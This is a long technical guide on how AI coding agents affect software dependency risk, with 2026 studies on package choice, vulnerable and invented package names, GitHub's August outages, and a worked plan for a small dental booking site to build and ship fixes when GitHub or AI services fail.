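Agents working in existing projects appear to use a much wider range of packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that five coding agents had submitted to 1,832 public projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external packages, but only 1.3% of the pull requests added a package that the project didn't already list.

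Both results can be true, because an agent editing a React project will import React even if it would otherwise have picked something else. The 3,988 packages come to about two per project, and the people who set up those projects had probably chosen most of them. A model's default choices matter more when nobody has chosen a project's packages yet.

Use can also be heavily concentrated in a few packages even when the full list is long. Among pull requests that imported any external package, 36% of those in TypeScript and JavaScript imported React, and 42% of those in Python imported the testing tool pytest. The thousands of rarely used packages don't reduce the damage when a heavily used one breaks.

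The 1.3% figure may also be too low. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents in the same collection of pull requests, and 45% of them were additions. That is about 24,000 added packages, whereas Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems instead of four languages and included more pull requests, but this can hardly explain an elevenfold difference. Twist and Zhang found additions in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which looks low for languages whose programmers add packages freely, so their method may have missed some. Until someone reconciles the two counts, a team shouldn't assume that its agent rarely adds packages.

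There is also evidence that AI tools do not have fixed favourite packages. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three recent agents build 50 small programs in each of four languages, and ran Claude Code three times on every task. Claude Code never declared the same set of packages in all three runs of a task. On average, two runs shared only 7% to 14% of the packages that either of them declared. The lists were short, so a single substitution lowers the overlap a lot, but an agent with one fixed answer per task would have declared the same packages each time. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that generative AI increases experimentation with new libraries and new combinations of them, though a new combination can still consist of very popular packages.

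None of these studies settles whether AI concentrates software on fewer packages. Settling it would require following comparable projects written with and without AI, and weighting each package by the number of applications that would stop working without it. The count would have to include indirect dependencies, since unrelated projects often share a package that neither of them named. Twist and Zhang excluded lockfiles, so they missed most indirect dependencies. The evidence supports the view that AI models, at least older ones, strongly favour certain packages for common jobs in new projects. But human programmers have favourites too, so this doesn't show that AI has narrowed the range of packages used across software as a whole.

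### Old versions, missing pieces and invented names

An AI tool can choose a sound package but a vulnerable version of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each import. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks had at least one version with a publicly known vulnerability. The models tended to choose old releases. For each model, the median version came out 9 to 31 months before that model's training data ended. They also often chose the same versions. For Requests, a popular package for fetching data over the web, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0.

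The headline percentages overstate the risk for an ordinary project. The researchers used only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, and where a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release. That rule probably explains why the most common vulnerable version in their results is Django 6.0.1, which appeared in January 2026, after nearly all the models' training data ended. Requests 2.31.0, however, looks like the models' own choice. If models from different companies keep writing the same old version into new projects, a flaw in that version becomes a common cause of failure that changing AI provider won't remove.

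About 11% of the version numbers didn't exist. Several models wrote OpenCV 4.8.0, for example, although the real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. An invented version at least causes a visible error during installation. Many old versions that do exist also failed to install because they need a component that Python removed in version 3.12.

Wang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions barely helped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the instruction. Giving the models a safe version for each package cut the share of affected tasks to between 11% and 28%. Teams should therefore look up safe versions and supply them to the model.

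In real pull requests the problem is smaller. Singla and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of the package versions that agents added or updated, compared with 1.64% for humans. The two groups may have worked on different tasks, which could explain the gap. They differed more in repairs, with human pull requests fixing 1,316 more vulnerabilities than they introduced and agent pull requests introducing 98 more than they fixed. When an agent chose a vulnerable version, moving to a safe one required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, in 37% of cases, compared with 13% for humans.

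AI-written projects can also lack things they need. Vangala and Malik ran each generated program in a clean container, an isolated environment with little installed beyond the language's basic tools. They compared the packages the agent declared, those the package manager installed and those the program loaded when it ran. In JavaScript, 49% of the declared packages never loaded, and 62% of the packages that did load were missing from the agent's list. Much of that 62% is transitive dependencies, which programmers don't normally list by hand, but the prompt had asked for them. On average, a JavaScript project installed more than eleven packages for each one the agent declared.

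C++ programs had a different gap. Of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts in C++, 28 failed because they needed a system library, such as OpenSSL, that was neither declared nor already installed. The agent repaired all 28 after receiving the error. A backup machine used to rebuild a service in an emergency may be as bare as the researchers' container, so it may also lack undeclared libraries that happen to be on a programmer's laptop.

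Models also name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a package under such a name and wait for someone to install it, which is called slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) examined 576,000 code samples from 16 models. They found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts and checked the package names against the live npm and PyPI registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist. These rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models of 2024, and the open-weight model's rate is now close to the others'.

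Invented package names are hard to count because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install scikit-learn but import sklearn. This mismatch accounts for most of the 4.6% of libraries that Latendresse and colleagues could not resolve. It also affected an earlier version of Churilov's paper, which listed 127 names as invented by all five models, although 26 of them came from correct import statements. The revised list has 104 names.

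Those 104 names matter most here, since one malicious package under such a name could reach customers of four competing AI companies. Attackers have made little use of this so far. About 1% of the invented names gained an owner within six months, and names that Churilov had accidentally published were registered about as often as the rest. But at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and someone registered another with malware after the experiment. An agent that runs the installation command will notice if nobody has registered the name, but it gets no such warning once an attacker owns it.

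### How one package harms many users

A package can disappear, change for the worse or come under an attacker's control, and the usual defences don't all cover the same cases.

The best-known package to disappear is left-pad, an eleven-line npm package that lengthens text by adding characters at the front. In March 2016 its author removed all his packages from npm after a dispute over the name of another package. Few programmers had chosen left-pad, but widely used tools depended on it through other packages, and builds failed around the world until npm restored it a few hours later. Websites that were already running stayed up. A lockfile would not have prevented a fresh build from failing, because the registry no longer had the version listed in it. npm later restricted authors' right to remove packages that others need.

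On 4 June 2026, most requests to GitHub's Copilot code review, an AI service that comments on proposed changes, returned errors for 85 minutes. GitHub (2026) traced the failure to a newly released version of a dependency that didn't work in the service's environment. The service had installed the latest release automatically, without enough testing. About 36,800 reviews failed, and many of the affected jobs kept running until they timed out. Engineers removed the bad version, and GitHub said it would pin the dependency to one exact version. The incident shows that an AI service can be a shared dependency and also rely on a fragile one. GitHub didn't name the package or suggest that an AI tool chose it.

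In March 2026 attackers published malicious releases of two popular packages: axios, which JavaScript programs use to send web requests, and LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program call many AI providers through one interface. The axios releases gave the attackers remote control of machines that installed them, and the LiteLLM releases stole passwords and access keys. The registries removed the releases within hours, but deleting the package did not undo the theft, so teams had to replace every key that an affected machine could reach.

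LiteLLM complicates backup planning. Teams install it partly so they can switch AI providers when one fails, but requests to the main provider and the backup then both pass through the same package.

| Event | An existing lockfile | A week's wait before new releases | A private copy made earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad removed | No help, because the file was gone | No help | Would have kept builds working |
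| Faulty release in Copilot code review | Would have kept the old version | Would have helped only if someone found the fault first | Would have helped if builds used the old version |
| Malicious axios and LiteLLM releases | Would have kept the old version | Would have outlasted the attack | Would have helped if builds used the old version |

A waiting period is least suited to GitHub's case. Malware harms many kinds of users, so someone usually reports it, but other users may not notice an incompatibility with one company's environment. GitHub needed to test the release in its own environment before relying on it.

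### Taking one dependency change through the checks

Suppose the programmers ask their coding agent for a feature that texts patients the day before an appointment. The agent writes the feature and adds two packages to the manifest, the file that lists the packages a project requires directly. One package connects to a messaging company, and the other formats dates. The tests pass. The numbers below are invented, but the steps apply to any project.

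1. *Produce a bill of materials.* A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions. The programmers should have one from before the change, and in npm the command `npm sbom` produces it. Theirs lists 412 packages. It should come from what the package manager installed, because Vangala and Malik found the agents' manifests too unreliable for this purpose, above all in JavaScript. The list covers packages only. The messaging company, the AI service and the DNS provider won't be on it, so the programmers keep a separate list of outside services.

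2. *Compare the lockfiles from before and after the change.* The manifest has two new lines, but the lockfile has 21 new packages, and one package that the booking form already used has moved to a newer version. Nobody asked for that update. The programmers reverse it and will consider it separately, so that if the booking form breaks next week they won't have to wonder whether the reminders did it. For changes the agent made months ago, the project's version history shows which commit first added each package and often whether an agent wrote it.

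3. *Confirm that each new package exists and that someone maintains it.* Existence alone is a weak test, since an attacker may have registered a name that a model invented. The programmers open the messaging company's documentation and follow its link to the registry, which leads to the same package that the agent chose. They check its age, recent releases and public source code. The date package is real too, but its only maintainer last published a release four years ago, and the agent used one function from it. JavaScript can format dates without help, so they have the agent remove the package. Four indirect dependencies go with it, which leaves 16 new packages to check.

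4. *Pin the versions.* The agent gave the messaging package a version range, which allows later releases. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified versions for 75% of the packages they added, but their count includes open-ended ranges, so it doesn't mean that 75% were pinned. The programmers look up a release without known vulnerabilities and write its exact number in the manifest. They save the lockfile with the code and have the build platform run `npm ci`, which installs exactly the locked versions and stops if the manifest and lockfile disagree.

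5. *Delay new releases.* The newest release of the messaging package came out yesterday, so the programmers take the previous one, which is three weeks old. They also set the package manager to refuse anything less than seven days old, including indirect dependencies. Seven days is a judgement, but it comfortably exceeds the few hours for which the malicious axios and LiteLLM releases were available. Urgent security fixes need an exception to the rule.

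6. *Keep a private copy.* The programmers store the package files in a private registry or in their own storage. Since GitHub owns npm, they avoid GitHub's other services for this. They then build the site on a fresh machine that can't reach npm. If the build fails, something is missing from the copy, and they have found this out on an ordinary afternoon.

After the release, they save a new bill of materials with it. When they learn of another compromised package, they can search the saved lists for the affected versions and know within minutes whether they ever shipped one. A list of today's packages isn't enough, because they may have since stopped using the bad version. They should also check the programmers' laptops and the build platform, where malware can run even if it never reaches the live site.

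Software can do most of this automatically. A person still has to decide whether to trust a stranger's package, and agents can add packages faster than two people can review them. A reasonable policy is to let agents use any package already in the lockfile but require approval for new ones, so that programmers spend their time reviewing new dependencies.

Like stored DNS answers, the private copy preserves mistakes, so someone must be able to find and delete bad releases. It also does not receive fixes automatically. Nor does it protect against an outage at the messaging company, when even a pinned package cannot reach the service. If that happens, the practice can telephone its patients, which is a better backup than a second messaging package.

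### Having AI write the function instead

The programmers removed the date package because the language already had the features they needed. AI makes it possible to remove packages more often, since a model can write a small replacement in minutes. At present, though, agents tend to add packages. When Vangala and Malik looked only at tasks that the language's standard library could handle alone, Claude Code still declared an outside package in about 92% of them. The prompt had asked for a dependency file, which may have encouraged this.

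In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) tested how far replacement can go. With the help of AI models, they built 44 Python modules using only the standard library, most of them substitutes for popular packages. A developer first described what each module had to do. One AI session then wrote the code, and a separate one wrote tests from the description, so that a misunderstanding in the code would not automatically carry over into the tests. The researchers also ran each module and the package it replaced on the same inputs and compared the results.

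All 44 modules passed these tests. Nineteen ran more than twice as fast as the originals, often because they left out features that most users don't need. Eleven ran at a similar speed, eight gave mixed results and six were much slower. The slow ones replaced packages that do their heavy computation in compiled code. A pure-Python version of AES encryption was 300 to 17,000 times slower than the original. For the 39 packages in the dependency comparison, the substitutes removed 88 packages maintained by 128 PyPI accounts. An attacker who takes over any of those accounts may be able to reach the users of its packages.

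The substitutes were less interchangeable than their perfect score suggests. Ding and Stevens also ran AI-written modules on human-written tests that the models had not seen. The module for YAML, a format for settings files, passed all 67 tests, but a module that retries failed operations passed 7 of 36, and one that locks files passed none of 13. Most of the 40 modules compared didn't use the names the tests expected, because the modules' descriptions hadn't specified those names. Ding and Stevens attribute these failures more to gaps in the descriptions than to faults in the code. The mismatch would still be a problem for a team replacing a package in a working application, because the application uses the old names too.

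They advise replacing a package when its job is narrow and stable and the team can test the substitute against the original. They would keep packages that rely on compiled code or offer many features that the application uses. left-pad would have been easy to replace. An encryption package is a poor candidate, partly because of speed but mainly because mistakes in encryption can pass every ordinary test and still expose patients' data.

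A team that replaces a package must also maintain the replacement. Ding and Stevens found no known vulnerabilities in their modules, but the original packages had none either at the versions tested, so this doesn't show that the new code is safer. When researchers find a flaw in a popular package, its maintainers can publish a fix and scanners can warn everyone who uses it, but nobody sends such a warning about a private function. If thousands of programmers ask the same model for the same function, they may receive the same mistake, and no bill of materials would show that their applications share it.

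For the dental site, the messaging package is a closer decision than the date package. If the messaging company accepts ordinary web requests, the agent could replace the company's package and the 16 new lockfile entries with perhaps twenty lines of code. The programmers would then have to test what happens when a message fails and watch for changes to the company's interface. That work is probably worthwhile if the site sends only one kind of reminder. If the practice later wants replies, delivery reports and several languages, the company's package becomes the better choice.

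## Keeping code and builds available when GitHub fails

Private copies of packages let the dental site's two programmers build without npm. The copies don't help much if the build runs on GitHub and GitHub is down, as it was for customers around the world three times in August 2026.

### What a copy of the code leaves out

Git gives every programmer the full history of the code, so an outage at GitHub rarely puts the code at risk. Teams can also exchange changes without a server. In the comments on *GitHub Outage* (2026), a blog post about the August failures, one programmer recalls a team that pulled changes directly from each other's machines when its server was down. Another replies that programmers also need to open pull requests, publish releases and deploy to test systems. Many companies do all of this through GitHub.

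Almost every step between a finished fix and a patient's browser failed at some point in 2026, as incident reports from GitHub show.

| Step | A failure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Send the change to GitHub | On 21 July, GitHub rejected about 12% of sign-ins over SSH, the encrypted connection many programmers and scripts use |
| Ask a colleague to review it | On 24 July, users couldn't open pull requests for 45 minutes |
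| Merge it | On 23 April, merges undid earlier changes in some repositories |
| Test and build it | On 6 August, a large share of GitHub Actions runs failed to start or finish |
| Download tools for the build | On 8 June, about 17% of signed-out requests to release downloads and similar pages timed out |
| Let other tools act on the code | On 10 June, about 9% of API requests failed because of sign-in errors |

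In an April update on its availability, GitHub (2026) names a dozen parts that a single pull request can touch, including Git storage, permissions, search and caches. If every pull request needed all twelve, and each part failed independently and was available 99.9% of the time, failures would block pull requests for more than 100 hours a year.

### How coding agents changed the load

GitHub began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale. Vlad Fedorov, the company's chief technology officer, attributes this mainly to the rapid growth of work by coding agents since the second half of December 2025.

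In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), Fedorov reports that monthly commits, or saved sets of changes, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. Merged pull requests grew more slowly, from about 90 million a month to 130 million. Completed Actions runs, apparently counted per day, rose from 15–30 million early in the year to more than 100 million. Demand for builds therefore grew much faster than the number of merged changes. This fits how agents work, since an agent may save and test many attempts before anyone merges one.

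GitHub hasn't published how many of the commits came from agents, so the case for blaming agents rests on timing and GitHub's own judgement. The case is still fairly strong, because the number of human programmers can't have doubled in four months. But blaming agents doesn't explain why GitHub did worse than its competitors, a question Gergely raised in *The Pulse* in April, when an outside tracker put GitHub's reliability for the month at 86%. GitHub's age is probably part of the answer, since in August it was still moving its main sign-in data out of its oldest shared database.

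Some of the extra traffic came from scrapers rather than customers' agents. On 27 April, scrapers using more than 600,000 internet addresses overloaded GitHub's search, and up to 65% of some searches failed. GitHub found that they had sent 30% of the day's search traffic, most of it within four hours.

### The outages of 6, 17 and 26 August

The outage of 6 August lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. It began while GitHub was installing a new version of an internal service that turns events, such as a programmer submitting code, into build jobs. Replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the traffic that moved elsewhere overloaded the other sites. The new version itself wasn't faulty. Sidecars, which are helper programs that carry each service's network traffic, ran short of processor time and memory and restarted. Errors then spread to caches, DNS and APIs in several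 clusters.

The service had little spare capacity because it still ran entirely in GitHub's own data centres. GitHub hadn't made moving it a priority because the service could normally queue work and catch up later, which was a reasonable assumption for a short fault. On 6 August engineers spent about two hours adding capacity and holding back incoming work, and then faced a large backlog. A hidden bug slowed them further, because GitHub was giving build machines jobs it had already withdrawn, and the machines kept trying to start them instead of taking valid work. GitHub couldn't automatically replay some events from the outage, so users had to trigger those builds again.

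On 17 August, a new peak in traffic triggered a GitHub outage. We use the duration in GitHub's monthly report, 7 hours and 35 minutes, though Fedorov's account gives 7 hours and 47 minutes. At GitHub's Central US site, a sidecar reached its limit on concurrent requests and didn't scale up. Requests backed up until four load balancers could accept no more connections. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes GitHub's first explanation, that the automatic scaling rule monitored the main service but not its sidecar.

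Those load balancers also handled the sign-in checks that other services needed, so trouble at one site disrupted the website, pull requests, Actions, APIs and Copilot. Engineers moved some traffic to another data centre and shut down the load-balancing software on the saturated machines. They also blocked a large number of repeated sign-in requests caused by a bug in client software. Most services then recovered quickly, though some Copilot services took longer.

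The GitHub Actions outage of 26 August lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. A burst of events arrived during the daily peak, when a database that Actions needed was already close to its limit. The database fell behind, and so did the service that assigns builds to machines. Switching to a replica helped only briefly. Engineers then limited incoming work by hand, but Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident*, notes that the limits were about 10% too high to protect the database. Once the database had recovered, the engineers gradually let the work back in. GitHub is adding an automatic limit.

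Fedorov's statement that neither of the first two outages came from a code or configuration change is accurate but easy to misread, because a routine deployment set off the first and an existing faulty scaling rule allowed the second. Customers could not have seen either weakness in advance, because a service running at 95% of its capacity looks much the same from outside as one running at 50%.

### Faults that more capacity would not have prevented

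A merge queue tests approved pull requests together and merges them in order. On 23 April, GitHub's queue began creating commits that undid changes merged earlier. This happened when a group contained more than one pull request and the team used squash merging, which turns each pull request into a single commit. The defect affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories and was not caused by load. Git still held all the original commits, but GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically.

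GitHub was still responding, as Amazon's DNS had been, so an automatic backup would not have started. A second copy of the repository would have picked up the damaged version at its next update.

Overload played a large part in only two of the eight incidents that GitHub reported in July, those on 9 and 25 July, and GitHub's own maintenance work set off the one on 25 July. Causes of the others included an expired certificate, a cancelled database job and a failure at an outside search provider. Two DNS failures in 2026 resembled Amazon's empty record. On 13 April an automated tool deleted a valid record because its data source had intermittently failed to list it. On 19 July automation misread incomplete data and disrupted DNS servers across GitHub. The company has since made the software keep the last good settings and reject incomplete data.

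Growth can also cause such faults indirectly, by forcing GitHub to change its systems quickly. On the day of the merge defect, internal DNS failed in one data centre because of a traffic-balancing mechanism that GitHub had introduced to support growth.

### GitHub's record since August and its move to Azure

GitHub counted two incidents in September and eight in October, the month covered by its latest report, published on 13 November. These counts leave out many smaller problems. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), which collects notices from GitHub's status page, lists 14 for September and 25 for October. At least one incident was open 7% of the time in October, compared with 19% in April and 10% in August. No single team was down for that long, since many notices concern one AI model or one minor feature. The record has improved since April but shows no clear trend since May. Later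 in November the status page listed several more incidents, which Pingoru's *Disruption with some GitHub services* (2026) marks as minor.

The most serious build failure of the autumn came on 5 October and lasted about three hours and 45 minutes. Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) describes how a partial network fault cut some connections between one GitHub region and the databases that its job-assignment service needed. The service waited for replies that never came, ran out of memory and restarted. Its jobs moved to a healthy region, which lacked the capacity to handle them and began to fail too.

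GitHub responded in part by extending its rules for which customers get build machines first during a shortage. Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer quoted in *GitHub Outage*, had argued in August that an overloaded system should reject its least important traffic instead of collapsing. A reader who manages hundreds of build machines doubted that GitHub could decide whose work mattered least, and another suggested starting with customers who don't pay. GitHub says only that it sets priority using a "customer profile", so a two-person team shouldn't count on getting machines early.

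GitHub's longer-term solution is to move to Azure, the cloud run by its owner, Microsoft. Azure carried 12% of GitHub's load in May and about 58% in August. In its July report, GitHub expected to have github.com out of its own data centres by the end of 2026. The move had stopped for about a month after an incident on 21 May, and GitHub missed its June target for Git traffic. Moving data is also a risk. On 27 October, GitHub was transferring database tables to Azure just after a clean-up job deleted 59 million records. The new copy fell up to an hour behind, and some apps got "not found" errors for repositories that existed.

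Azure gives GitHub more capacity but concentrates the risk. Much of the traffic has gone to one region, Central US, where the 17 August outage occurred. *Quick thoughts on GitHub's Sept 23 incident* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses another failure there, in which botched maintenance left a database with too few working copies. GitHub plans to add a second Azure region so that it can survive the loss of one. Both regions would still depend on Azure, and IncidentHub records an Azure outage in October 2025 that degraded several GitHub services for about nine hours.

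GitHub said in April that it had started working towards using several clouds. Okemwa (2026), in *Rampant AI‑driven GitHub outages force Microsoft into an unlikely alliance*, reported in June that Microsoft had turned to Amazon for help with the load. LeMagIT's *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture* (2026) describes a plan to separate repository storage from the machines that process Git requests, which should make each easier to expand. Renting capacity from Amazon does not ensure that GitHub can run there when Azure fails, so for now customers should plan as if GitHub depends on Azure.

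### Why self-hosted build machines stalled

GitHub Actions runs each job on a *runner*, a machine that either GitHub supplies or the customer owns. The 6 August outage also stopped customers' own runners, called self-hosted, contrary to what customers often expect, because these runners still get their work from GitHub. When a programmer sends in code, GitHub turns that event into a job, and the runner collects the job. The customer owns the data plane, but GitHub keeps the control plane, which failed that day.

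Some self-hosted runners also stayed stuck after GitHub recovered because they kept retrying withdrawn jobs, and people had to restore them by hand. Jobs for self-hosted runners got stuck again on 26 August, and GitHub deployed a change to release them.

Self-hosted runners help with some faults. The outage of 5 October disrupted the assignment of jobs to GitHub's own runners but did not affect self-hosted ones. On 19 July, an expired certificate delayed jobs on self-hosted runners and on the larger machines that GitHub rents out, while GitHub's standard runners worked normally. A team that can use both self-hosted and standard runners has some protection from faults like these, but none from a failure in the part of GitHub that creates the jobs.

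A second build platform has similar limits. *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (Hochstein, 2026) examines a failure at Buildkite, a rival service, that happened one day before GitHub's third August outage. Because the failures fell on different days, having both services could have helped. But outside build platforms commonly wait for a message from GitHub and then download the code from it, so a second platform is a backup only once the team connects it to another copy of the code.

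### Preparing a way around GitHub

For the dental site, the backup can be an ordinary server rented from a different company. A self-hosted runner would also work, as long as someone can log in and run a build without waiting for GitHub to send a job.

1. *List everything a release takes from GitHub.* The programmers search their build files for GitHub's addresses and follow one release from start to finish. They find the code, a testing tool downloaded from a release page and several ready-made build steps stored in other people's repositories. They also find that they sign in to their error-monitoring service with their GitHub accounts.

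2. *Mirror the repository.* On the backup server, `git clone --mirror` makes a copy with every branch and tag, and a scheduled job updates it every 15 minutes. The job runs on the server, since a mirror that GitHub Actions updates would stop along with Actions. Large files kept in Git LFS, an add-on that stores them outside the main repository, need a separate copy. So do issues and review comments. The mirror copies mistakes and deletions as well, so the programmers also save a dated copy each week with `git bundle` and keep it for three months. An alarm tells them if an update fails. GitHub's SSH fault of 21 July, for example, affected the keys that such jobs often use.

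3. *Store finished builds and build tools elsewhere.* After every release, the build platform copies the finished program to storage in the cloud that runs the site. If a new release turns out to be bad while GitHub is down, the programmers can put back the previous one without building anything. Next to it they keep the build tools and the private package copies they already have.

4. *Move the build into a script.* Many teams write their build steps in GitHub's own workflow format, which other machines can't run directly. The programmers put the real work into a script, `release.sh`, and reduce the GitHub workflow to a few lines that call it. Every normal release then tests most of the emergency procedure as well.

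5. *Separate sign-in and secrets.* GitHub doesn't show stored secrets again after someone saves them, so the programmers keep the originals in a password manager. Their cloud normally accepts a short-lived credential that GitHub issues to each build, and GitHub can't be relied on to issue one during an outage. They create an emergency cloud account that can deploy the site and change deployment permissions but can't read patient records. It requires a physical security key, and each programmer has one. The server, the mirror and the password manager must all accept sign-ins that don't go through GitHub.

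6. *Rehearse.* Every three months, they block GitHub and npm on the backup server and release a trivial change from it. The programmer who didn't write the instructions follows them, from a copy on a laptop. In the first rehearsal the build stops because a test downloads sample data from GitHub. They copy the data to the server and try again.

The instructions should also say when to use them. The programmers decide that an ordinary feature can always wait until GitHub is back. They will use the emergency route only if a fault harms patients or stops bookings and GitHub has been down for 30 minutes.

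### Shipping a security fix during an eight-hour outage

Suppose GitHub fails at 1:40 p.m. on a Monday, and nobody knows yet that it will stay down until 9:40 p.m. At 2:05 p.m., a patient reports that changing a number in the link to a booking shows someone else's appointment.

The programmers first stop the leak by using a switch in the site's own settings to turn off the page that displays bookings. New bookings still work, and the practice answers questions by telephone. This step takes ten minutes and makes the remaining work much less urgent, so it belongs at the top of the instructions.

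At 2:20, with GitHub still down, they start the emergency procedure. They pause the job that updates the mirror, because once GitHub is back, the job could delete a branch that exists only on the mirror. They then check which commit is live and create a branch from it, because the newest code on the mirror includes a half-finished calendar they merged that morning. A coding agent can help if its provider is up, but an agent that runs through GitHub may be down too, as Copilot was on 17 August.

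By 3:10 one programmer has written the fix and a test that tries to open another patient's booking. They can't use a pull request, so the other programmer downloads the branch from the mirror, reads the changes and records their approval. The backup server runs `release.sh`, and all the tests pass.

Before deploying, they use the emergency account to withdraw GitHub's permission to change the live site, a step that is easy to forget. Otherwise, a release that was waiting in GitHub's queue when the outage began could run hours later, when GitHub recovers, and replace the fixed site with the vulnerable one. They can't cancel that release while GitHub is down, but the cloud will reject it once the permission is gone.

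They deploy to one server at 3:50, confirm that the altered link no longer works, and update the rest. At 4:10 they turn the booking page back on. If they had waited for GitHub, the page would have stayed off for at least another five and a half hours, plus the time GitHub needed to clear its backlog.

After GitHub recovers, they cancel the old releases in its queue. They push the emergency branch to GitHub, open a normal pull request and merge the fix into the main branch so that the next release doesn't bring the bug back. They restore GitHub's permission to deploy and restart the mirror job only after these steps are done. They also check the emergency account's log for any action neither of them took.

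The fix would have taken longer if it had required a new version of a package, because the private store holds only versions the site has already used and npm might also have been unavailable. In that case, they would have kept the page off until they could get the package from a source they trusted.

### What the preparations cost

Each measure creates another copy of something valuable or another way into the live site. The times below are rough estimates for two programmers and one small site.

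| Measure | Upkeep | Security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repository mirror and weekly copies | Half a day to set up, then occasional failed updates | A thief has a second place to steal the code from, along with any passwords in its history |
| Stored builds and tools | A small storage bill and a monthly clean-up | Someone may redeploy an old build with a known vulnerability |
| Backup build server | An hour or two of updates a month | An attacker who controls it can alter the next emergency release |
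| Emergency deployment | Half a day per rehearsal, four times a year | It bypasses GitHub's required reviews and automatic checks |
| Separate sign-in | A test twice a year and a change whenever someone leaves | A stolen key can change the live site at any time, so every use should send an alert |

The team can limit some of these drawbacks by giving the mirror read-only access to GitHub and keeping the backup server switched off between updates and rehearsals, although the mirror must then be hosted elsewhere.

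Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often an urgent fix would be needed during an outage. The three August outages lasted about 21 hours in total, or 2.8% of the month. If every month were that bad and the dental site needed four urgent fixes a year at random times, there would be about an 11% chance of needing at least one during an outage. August was unusually bad, and some builds worked throughout, so the true figure is probably lower. But outages and urgent fixes don't happen at random times. All three outages began on weekdays between 13:40 and 15:22 UTC, when programmers in Europe and much of America are at work and most likely to be releasing software.

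At those odds the mirror, the stored builds and the separate sign-in are easy to justify, because they cost little and also help if someone deletes the repository or GitHub suspends the account. The rehearsed deployment takes about two working days a year, which is reasonable for a site that holds patients' appointments but probably too much for one that only lists opening hours. A second commercial build platform would be hard to justify for either. A company with 200 programmers might decide differently, because its whole staff loses a working day each time its builds stop.

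## Planning for an AI service that stops answering

With the backup server in place, the dental site's two programmers can release a fix without GitHub. They still depend on two AI tools, the coding agent that helps them write the site and the chat window that answers patients, and an outage does different damage in each case.

### What stops when the AI stops

If the coding agent fails, patients notice nothing, and the programmers work more slowly or leave the job until the next day. An outage does more harm if the team requires an AI review before every merge, because the AI service is then a hard dependency of every release. When Copilot code review failed for 85 minutes in June, teams with this rule had to wait or override it. An outage also does more harm if the programmers have accepted thousands of lines that neither of them has read, since they then need the agent to repair what it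 wrote. The dental site's programmers keep AI reviews optional, and at least one of them reads every change to the booking and sign-in code.

An AI agent that looks stuck may have already finished its task. On 20 August 2026, a regional database outage delayed the status and results of tasks that users had given Copilot's cloud agent. The incident lasted almost ten hours, but GitHub reported that the tasks finished. A programmer who lost patience and restarted a task could have ended up with two versions of the same change.

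If the AI service behind the chat window fails, patients notice at once and can telephone instead, so the harm is small. Losing a model that sorted the practice's incoming emails into urgent and routine would be more dangerous, because a message about a swollen jaw might sit unread without anyone seeing an error.

If a team buys both services from one company, both can fail together. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI had errors across its APIs, ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, which The Next Web (2026) counted as the company's fourth disruption in four days. A team that used OpenAI for everything would have had a broken chat window and no agent to help fix it. But a company's products don't always fail together. For its 3 September incident, OpenAI listed ChatGPT and Codex as affected, but not the APIs that other companies' software calls, so news that ChatGPT is down is a reason to test the chat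 window before switching anything.

### What the published uptime figures count

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their availability over a rolling 90 days. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the figures as of 4 September 2026, and the last column below converts them into hours.

| Service | Uptime over 90 days | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
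| Codex | 100% | None |
| claude.ai | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Claude API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |

Anthropic's uptime figures had improved over the summer from the 98.82% for claude.ai and 99.17% for its API that Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 June. OpenAI's had fallen from the 99.91% for ChatGPT and 99.99% for its APIs that OpenAI (2026) reported for the winter of 2025–26.

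OpenAI listed four parts of Codex as affected on 25 July and 3 September, both within the 90 days, so the 100% for Codex can't mean that it never failed. OpenAI says it aggregates its figures across all customer tiers, models and error types. An outage of one model may therefore barely change the percentage, even though customers who use only that model lose the whole service.

Reliability looks far worse when measured by the hours in which any incident was open. Pingoru recorded open incidents at claude.ai for 51% of June but only 1% of September. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) gives 58% for July and 48% for the first half of November. These figures overstate the disruption because they include delayed cost reports and faults in the advertising business, and because an incident stays open until somebody closes it. Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. IsDown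 (2026) counted 24 official incidents at Anthropic in January, 14 at OpenAI and none at Google Gemini or xAI, but a company with no official incidents may simply not have announced any.

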